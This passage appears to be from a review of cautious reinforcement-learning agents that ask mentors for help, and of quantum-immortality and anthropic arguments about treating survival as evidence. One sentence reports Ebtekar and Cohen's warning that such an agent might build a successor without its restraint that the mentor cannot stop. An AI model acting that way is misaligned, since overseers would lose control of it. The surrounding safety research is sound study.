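The agent acts for itself only when every hypothesis it still considers gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. Kosoy proves that if the agent plans over a horizon 10,000 times longer, the bound on its total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of times it asks for help grows about tenfold. The proof requires finite numbers of states and hypotheses, but a real-world agent will rarely see exactly the same state twice.

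### Pessimism and precedent

Another approach is to make the agent plan for dangers it considers unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* by Cohen and Hutter (2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 99 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. At this setting, the second machine, which assigned a fault a probability of 5 per cent, would have to include the model in which the valve is faulty, so it would leave the valve shut.

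An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor. It asks for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent would in its own worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent's models include a copy of the true environment in which the event leads to zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, the copy and the true environment make the same predictions, so experience can't change the odds between them. By contrast, the odds on AIXI's deathless twin rise with every risk AIXI survives. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore never stops taking the deadly copy into account. Its caution comes from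 the prior, which gives some probability to disaster after every new event that the models can describe.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most the fraction of belief it ignores divided by the prior weight of the deadly copy. If that weight is one in a million, the agent must ignore no more than one part in a hundred million of its belief to keep this bound at or below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action at first, which can greatly raise the weight of the true environment and its copy.

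A precedent is weaker evidence of safety when the danger depends on chance. Suppose the mentor mistakenly opens the second machine's valve sixteen times without an explosion. If the machine considers only "sound" and "faulty" and counts its survival as evidence, the probability of a fault falls to just under 1 per cent. At 99 per cent pessimism, it drops that hypothesis and starts opening the valve itself. About 19 per cent of faulty machines would survive sixteen openings and reach this point. If the machine takes its survival as given, the probability stays at 5 per cent and it still leaves the valve shut.

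Ebtekar and Cohen give a bound that covers repeated events. Their agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, far below anything it will actually receive. Once it is used to rewards near the maximum, it has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It can cause an event for the nth time by its own choice only if

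n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K − C),

where the logarithm is to base 2, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the agent cannot choose to open the valve until a mentor has opened it 36 times. A faulty valve would last that long only about 2 per cent of the time. Each extra bit in the event's description halves the right-hand side, so protection against complicated dangers requires an enormous L.

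The agent also does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But it cannot be computed, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

Caution loses reward when the world turns out to be safe, as with the first machine's lost bonuses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measures this loss in a simulated choice between actions, some of which may be traps. Its cautious agent plans for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. In a relatively safe setting, it had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

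### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the agent's whole life. They prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help on a fixed share of steps or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the agent's risk relative to the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help can go to zero.

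*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Its central assumption is that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the states. The agent keeps a list of states in which it has asked for help. It takes an action if the action matches the mentor's answer in a nearby state on the list, and otherwise it asks.

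The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and the similarity assumption allows it to apply what it learns about danger to states that the mentor has never seen. Plaut and colleagues explain that nobody in the real world observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred. The algorithm doesn't use the agent's own survival, so its guarantee is the same whether or not survival counts as evidence.

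Both the regret and the number of requests grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To reduce the bound on the share of steps that need help tenfold, the agent must run 10,000 times longer with one dimension and 10^22 times longer with ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say this remains a major open problem.

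### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that either acts or abstains at each step. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and reveals nothing about the reward for acting. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

The agent has no mentor, but it knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and it assumes that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.4 the reward must still be at least 0.1, but at a distance of 3 it could be as low as -2.5. The agent can explore nearby situations, where a mistake can lose only a little, and abstain in distant ones. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret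 goes to zero if its situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

They also prove that no algorithm can always succeed. Suppose every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, where T is also the number of steps. If acting earns a reward of 1 every time, an agent that always abstains gives up a total reward of T. If acting instead loses an amount roughly proportional to T, a single attempt to find out is ruinous. No algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero in both cases.

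The assumption of gradual change also excludes dangers that begin abruptly. If the valve is harmless up to some pressure and explodes at any pressure above it, safe openings just below that pressure give the machine no warning.

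## Judging the claim that one will always survive: quantum suicide and quantum immortality

An agent gives up rewards to be cautious because it thinks it can die. Some physicists and philosophers have argued that, if one interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, an observer should always expect to find itself alive, whatever danger it faces. This claim, called quantum immortality, comes from a thought experiment known as quantum suicide. The argument is theoretical, and even people who take it seriously warn against acting on it. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre writes that it would be "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let the idea guide a life-and-death decision.

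### The thought experiment

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. A particle can be in a superposition of two states, such as spin up and spin down, and each state has a number called its amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. On a single-world interpretation only one result occurs, but on the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both occur in separate branches of the world. An observer who makes the measurement splits into two successors, one in each branch, and the squared size of a branch's amplitude is called its weight.

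Several people thought of the experiment independently. According to Ćirković (2004), in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, the physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to write about it, in 1986. Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published versions within the next two years. The best-known version, in Tegmark's *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1998), uses a gun that measures a particle's spin each time someone pulls the trigger. The gun fires at the experimenter if the spin is down and only clicks if it is up. If there is a single world, the experimenter will almost certainly die within a few rounds, but under the many-worlds interpretation there is always a branch in which the experimenter has heard only clicks.

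Suppose the machine with the gas valve takes the experimenter's place. Each opening of the valve is one round, and the valve now explodes if a particle's spin turns out to be down, which has a probability of one half in each round.

Tegmark later posted a cautionary note, reproduced in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), that lists three conditions for the experiment. The randomness must be quantum, so that the experimenter really enters a superposition of being alive and dead. Death must come before the experimenter can become aware of the result, which for a human means well within a hundredth of a second. The device must also be virtually certain to kill, since otherwise many of the survivors will be injured.

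### Whether survival supports many worlds

Suppose the machine starts with odds of 1 to 100 in favour of many worlds, a probability of about 1 per cent, and survives ten rounds. In a single world, its chance of surviving was 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024. In many worlds, ten rounds produce 1,024 branches of equal weight. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) stresses that one branch always contains a living observer, however many rounds there are. The probability of the machine's survival under many worlds therefore depends on whether it counts the other 1,023 branches, in which it dies.

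| How the machine treats its survival | Likelihood in a single world | Likelihood in many worlds | Odds on many worlds after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as evidence, using branch weights | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 to 100 |
| Takes it as given under both hypotheses | 1 | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Counts it in a single world but ignores fatal branches in many worlds | 1/1,024 | 1 | 10.24 to 1 |

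Only the last calculation supports many worlds. It raises the probability from 1 per cent to 91 per cent by applying a different rule to each hypothesis. A machine that applied either rule to both hypotheses would leave the odds at 1 to 100.

The argument for the mixed calculation is that a survivor was certain to exist if there are many worlds, but unlikely to exist if there is only one. Self-sampling from survivors alone gives the same factor of 1,024, while self-indication leaves the odds unchanged if it counts observers by branch weight.

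If the engineer instead watches from a safe distance, starting from the same odds, she has successors in every branch and so no fatal branches to ignore. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the successors who see the machine intact have a total weight of 1/1,024, which equals the chance of seeing it intact in a single world. Her odds therefore stay at 1 to 100. Tegmark called it perhaps the greatest irony of quantum mechanics that the survivor "can never convince anyone else".

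Thomas's comparison of Jack on Earth with Jill on Mars makes this disagreement hard to defend. The engineer saw every round, knows as much about the trigger as the machine does, and agrees that if many worlds is true, a surviving machine was certain to exist in some branch. Yet one ends at 91 per cent and the other at 1 per cent.

Both should also consider that the trigger may have jammed. Suppose their initial odds are 100 to 1 to 1 for a working trigger in a single world, a working trigger in many worlds, and a jammed trigger. After ten quiet rounds, the engineer is 91 per cent sure of a jam. If the machine ignores fatal branches, it gives many worlds and a jam about 48 per cent each. Further rounds cannot help it decide between these two, because it treats its survival as certain under both.

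The philosopher David Papineau, who defends many worlds, denied in 2004 that survival supports it. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien 2025) sets out his reasoning. When someone measures a spin, many worlds guarantees that some successor of theirs will find it up. But someone who finds it up also learns that they are that successor, which many worlds made no more likely than other interpretations did. Without this distinction, anyone could confirm many worlds without a deadly device, by making ten harmless spin measurements. Whatever sequence of results they got would have had a chance of 1 in 1,024 in a single world, but in many worlds it was certain to occur somewhere. Seeing it would therefore raise a 1 per cent probability for many worlds to 91 per cent.

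O'Brien replies that after a harmless measurement I could have found myself in another branch, but after a deadly one there is only one successor I could be. On the view of personal identity associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, being the same person consists only of physical and psychological continuity, so "I am the survivor" means only that the survivor is the survivor. According to O'Brien, Papineau must assume a further fact about which future branch was mine all along, and many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation don't believe in such facts.

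The engineer's calculation does not need such a fact, however. She calculates the weight of the branches in which the machine is intact, and the machine can do the same calculation before the first round. Parfit's view gives a reason to say that the survivor is the only successor, but it does not give the survivor's branch a weight of 1.

O'Brien also argues that accepting Papineau's reasoning makes it harder to explain the fine-tuning of physical constants by supposing many universes, because the reasoning has the same structure as the philosopher Roger White's objection to such explanations. White points out that other universes don't make this one more likely to permit life. Papineau and two other prominent supporters of many worlds, David Wallace and Sean Carroll, have all indicated that they find many-universe explanations of fine-tuning viable. They could answer, as Sober did, that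 the machine existed before the danger, whereas nobody existed before the constants had their values. O'Brien thinks this answer relies on the same doubtful facts about identity.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, avoids the question of who survived by taking as evidence only that reality contains life at all. When histories with life are rare enough, the existence of life is surprising with only one history and almost certain with many. A critic who follows White would answer that we know, more specifically, that life arose in our own history.

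Every calculation that uses branch weights assumes that they work as probabilities, even though many worlds implies that every result occurs. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that many worlds accounts for probability rather better than orthodox views do. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no attempt to derive the Born rule from many worlds can succeed. If they are right, many worlds does not give a likelihood of 1/1,024 for ten quiet rounds, but it also gives no probabilities for ordinary experiments. That would be a reason to reject many worlds, not to replace 1/1,024 with 1.

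### Whether to expect survival

A separate question is what the machine should expect before the next round. In a well-known 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, the philosopher David Lewis held that observers who are about to split should divide their expectations among their successors' experiences, in proportion to branch weight. A branch in which the observer is dead contains no such experience. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes Lewis's statement that the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all". On this view, the observer should place all expectation on branches with a survivor and therefore be certain of surviving.

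Lewis drew what he called a "terrifying corollary" of many worlds. He argued that every cause of death is ultimately quantum-mechanical, so for any danger there is some branch, perhaps with a very small weight, in which the victim lives. If many worlds is true, we should therefore expect to live forever. But the argument doesn't guarantee health, so we should also expect our bodies to keep deteriorating while we remain just short of death. Lewis rejected many worlds, mainly because of its difficulties with probability.

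Papineau (2003), in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, answers a similar argument by another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis. You can either spend an hour in a box that has a 50 per cent chance of killing you, or refuse and face a one-in-five chance of an unpleasant punishment. Suppose that life is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the punishment lowers the value of life by 10. Refusing is then worth 98. Getting in is worth 50 if you count every outcome, but 100 if you count only the outcomes in which you have a living successor. Peter Lewis thought that many worlds required the second way of counting, so you should get in.

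Papineau finds no good reason for counting this way. One might argue that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any should be left out of the calculation. But people can reasonably care about things they will never experience, such as whether a secret garden flourishes after their death. And if future experiences are valuable, an outcome that lacks them is worse. The argument would also apply in a single world, where it would wrongly imply that people should ignore the risk of death.

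Another possible reason is Peter Lewis's claim that the probabilities of outcomes with a living successor "need to be renormalized until they sum to one". Papineau calls this premature. A successor who climbs out of the box should be certain of having survived, but that certainty doesn't apply to the earlier choice of whether to get in, when the person faces branches of equal weight, one of them fatal. Papineau would make an exception if conscious minds divided the world into branches, because then no branch would lack a mind, and so none would be fatal. Most versions of many worlds don't assume this.

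O'Brien objects that the many-worlds interpretation has no objective probabilities for the chooser to match, since every outcome occurs. On this view, "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?", which the Born rule answers in full, or "Given that I shall have a successor somewhere, what will that successor experience?", to which fatal branches are irrelevant. O'Brien compares the second question to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Your income in futures without a child does not affect the answer.

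The comparison works for predicting what a successor will experience, but it is a poor guide to deciding whether to face the danger. Someone choosing which of two jobs to apply for should consider how likely each employer is to hire them as well as what each would pay. Likewise, getting into the box changes how much of the total weight contains a successor. O'Brien can answer that in many worlds a successor is certain to exist either way, and that someone concerned only with their own experience has no reason to care about its weight. This preference is coherent, but it does not follow from quantum mechanics. The physicist David Deutsch, another supporter of many worlds, points out that it requires the additional assumption that decision-makers should ignore the histories from which they are absent, and he guesses that this assumption is false.

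The assumption also makes expectations depend on tiny delays. Suppose each round destroys the machine with a probability of 99 per cent. If destruction is immediate, then under Lewis's rule the machine should be certain of surviving. Now add a red lamp that lights for one second before each explosion. The same branches still end in explosions, but the machine now has successors who see the lamp, with a total weight of 99 per cent. Under the same rule, it should therefore expect a 99 per cent chance of seeing the lamp and then nothing more.

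The philosopher Charles Sebens argues that the ordinary risk returns even if the delay between the split and death is too short for thought. During that delay there are several copies, and none has reason to be sure that it will live. The survivor can work out afterwards what it should have believed then. The physicist Lev Vaidman accepts that instantaneous death makes the usual probabilities harder to justify. But once we have justified them in all other cases, Vaidman thinks it natural to apply them here too, and regards the large total weight of worlds with dead successors as a good reason not to play.

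O'Brien thinks vacuum decay would leave no such delay. Nobody could see it coming, and if branching spreads no faster than light, an observer is never already on a doomed branch without knowing it. There may be no definite answer to whether branching spreads this way.

Wallace thinks the reasons for expecting survival "do not really withstand close inspection", though he admits that his objections are not a conclusive refutation. He has derived the Born rule from principles of rational choice, which require an agent to weigh its future branches by their squared amplitudes. An agent who prefers certain life to certain death should then also prefer life in high-weight branches and death in low-weight ones to the reverse. O'Brien replies that the derivation shows how agents should weigh outcomes they care about, but assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether their own absence is one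 of those outcomes.

To break the deadlock, O'Brien imagines a civilisation that discovers its power stations should trigger vacuum decay within minutes, although they have been running for over twenty years. Its people conclude that many worlds is true and that the stations destroy them in almost every branch. Many are terrified at first, but as decades pass in apparent safety, most come to expect survival. O'Brien takes this as a sign that the expectation suits human beings better. But the test includes only survivors. Equally lucky people in a single world would lose their fear in the same way, and O'Brien agrees that they would have no guarantee of surviving.

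### Real deaths and absurd uses

Even if the reasoning worked for Tegmark's gun, it would not follow that people survive ordinary causes of death. Tegmark says that most accidents and illnesses do not meet the three conditions, because people usually lose awareness gradually. Someone who could never experience a sudden end could still become less and less conscious. Aguirre adds that if consciousness could only be fully on or off, the same reasoning would imply that nobody experiences falling asleep or going under anaesthetic.

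Tegmark has also changed his mind about the ideal case and now thinks the experimenter should expect only the normal chance of survival. The surviving branch has much less weight than the world in which the experiment began, so an observer is correspondingly less likely to find themselves in it. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, says that expecting to survive and treating survival as evidence for many worlds are both part of one "Quantum Suicide Fallacy".

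If ignoring fatal branches were legitimate, one could use it to obtain almost any result. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (2026), an April Fools' Day paper, proposes solving hard computing problems by guessing the answer and killing all observers if the guess is wrong. In every branch with survivors, the guess would be right. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* imagines a network that painlessly kills everyone on Earth the moment any one person is unhappy, which by this logic would guarantee permanent happiness. Both schemes remove the people who would have seen a failure, without making a correct guess or a happy world more probable.

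### Normalisation and a dangerous choice

Peter Lewis's renormalising is the same operation as normalising a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, which offers a safe and a risky action, shows how this affects a choice. The risky action has a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. Without normalising, always taking it is worth only 2/3, compared with 1 for always taking the safe action.

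Normalisation removes the chance of ending, so the risky policy appears to give a reward of 2 at every step for ever. Since the reward at step t has a weight of 2^-t, the policy's calculated value becomes

2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2,

and the agent chooses it.

Treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst also gives the risky policy a higher value than treating that probability as death, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1, the smallest in this environment, at each step.

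| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risky action | Value of always taking the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 4/3 | 1 |
| Removed by normalisation | 2 | 1 |

The size of the risk has no effect on the choices of an agent that normalises. If the risky action gives a reward of r and ends the interaction with probability q, the policy's true value is r × (1 − q)/(1 + q), but its normalised value is r for any q below 1. At q = 1/2, the reward would have to exceed 3 to justify the risk, but the normalising agent takes the risk for any reward above 1, even if q is 99 per cent.

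This agent may know exactly how dangerous the action is, but it wrongly leaves the danger out when it calculates the action's value. On average it will actually collect 2/3, and only one such agent in 1,024 will still be running after ten steps. An agent that normalises its forecasts assumes from the start that it will live for ever, whereas AIXI comes to predict this only as it survives more steps.

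### Why the past and the future differ

A machine that takes its survival so far as given excludes only the histories in which it has already died. It could still die at the next step, and its choice of action affects how probable that is. To exclude that possibility too, it needs the further assumption that Deutsch identified.

The answers to the two questions are independent. After ten rounds, the machine may or may not have raised its odds on many worlds, and it may or may not expect to survive if many worlds is true. The table shows the chance of destruction it should expect in the eleventh round in each case.

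| Odds on many worlds after ten rounds | If it weighs fatal branches normally | If it ignores future fatal branches in many worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 10.24 to 1 | 50% | 4.4% |

A machine that assigns a 91 per cent probability to many worlds can still assign a 50 per cent probability to its destruction in the next round. It gets the lower figure of 4.4 per cent only if it ignores fatal branches both when it interprets its record and when it predicts the next round. The engineer, who ignores none of them, expects 50 per cent. If 1,024,000 machines began the experiment in a single world, about a thousand would reach the eleventh round and about five hundred would survive it.

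### Existence as evidence of living again

Huemer (2019), in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality*, argues that death is not permanent. The argument starts from the possibility that time is infinite in both directions. Henri Poincaré proved that a physical system confined to a bounded range of states will return arbitrarily close to an earlier state infinitely many times. If something like this holds for the universe or for a larger system of universes, people almost exactly like you will appear again and again. Huemer calls a theory of persons "permissive" if such a person could be you, and "restrictive" if you can live only once.

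Suppose a restrictive theory is true and your chance of being born in this century was 1 per cent. No earlier century had a lower chance, so the chances for the last 200 centuries would add up to at least 200 per cent, which is impossible. Any other positive figure leads to the same result if we go back far enough. Huemer concludes that, on a restrictive theory with an infinite past, the probability that you are alive now is zero. Since you are alive, either the past is finite or you can live more than once. If you can live more than once, you will come back infinitely many times in an infinite future.

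Huemer supports this with a story about two demons who kidnap people. One tosses a coin ten times and releases the victim only if every toss lands heads. The other does the same with infinitely many tosses. A victim who goes free should conclude that the first demon was responsible, because the chance of release was 1 in 1,024 with the first and zero with the second. The victim is right to count survival as evidence here. But the victim was alive before the tosses and could wonder what would happen, whereas nobody wonders beforehand whether they will be born.

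McCutcheon, in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, argues that "I exist now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so it has probability 1 on both theories of persons and favours neither. The prisoner who survives the firing squad has more specific evidence, because he knows that marksmen fired at him and that he is still alive. If he had fainted before the shots and woken with no memory of them, he could still truthfully say "I exist now", but he would have no reason to suspect that anyone had spared him.

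Huemer had anticipated part of this objection, noting that your existence is evidence that your parents were not infertile, even though you were never uncertain that you existed. McCutcheon replies that "my parents were infertile" is a claim about the speaker's own circumstances and could not be true of any speaker. A theory of persons is the same for everyone, so the fact that only existing people can consider it does not favour either version. McCutcheon makes an exception for theories that predict no observers at all. Brewer and colleagues' rule leads to much the same verdict, because it counts existence only against hypotheses on which there would probably have been no observers. An infinite past could contain plenty of observers even if each lived only once.

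Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects instead to treating the chance that your life falls in any particular century as exactly zero. That chance gets arbitrarily small as the period considered grows, but Täljedal denies that we may set it to zero when we reason about things that exist. If we could, we would have to conclude that only things that last forever exist, since any finite span is a vanishing fraction of infinite time.

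Huemer can answer that the chance of your being born in a given century cannot be positive, because equal positive chances for infinitely many centuries add up to more than one. But it cannot be zero either, because in standard probability theory the chance of your ever being born would then also be zero. So the probability of a single birth cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many centuries. Huemer knows that such even spreads fail for quantities like the mass of the universe, and replies that an uneven spread over time would be arbitrary because no century is special. The same difficulty would arise for any event that can happen only once, such as a particular coin toss, so it is weak evidence for a conclusion about persons.

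Even if Huemer were right that a person will live again at some time in an infinite future, possibly with no memory of this life, the next opening of the valve would be just as likely to end this one.
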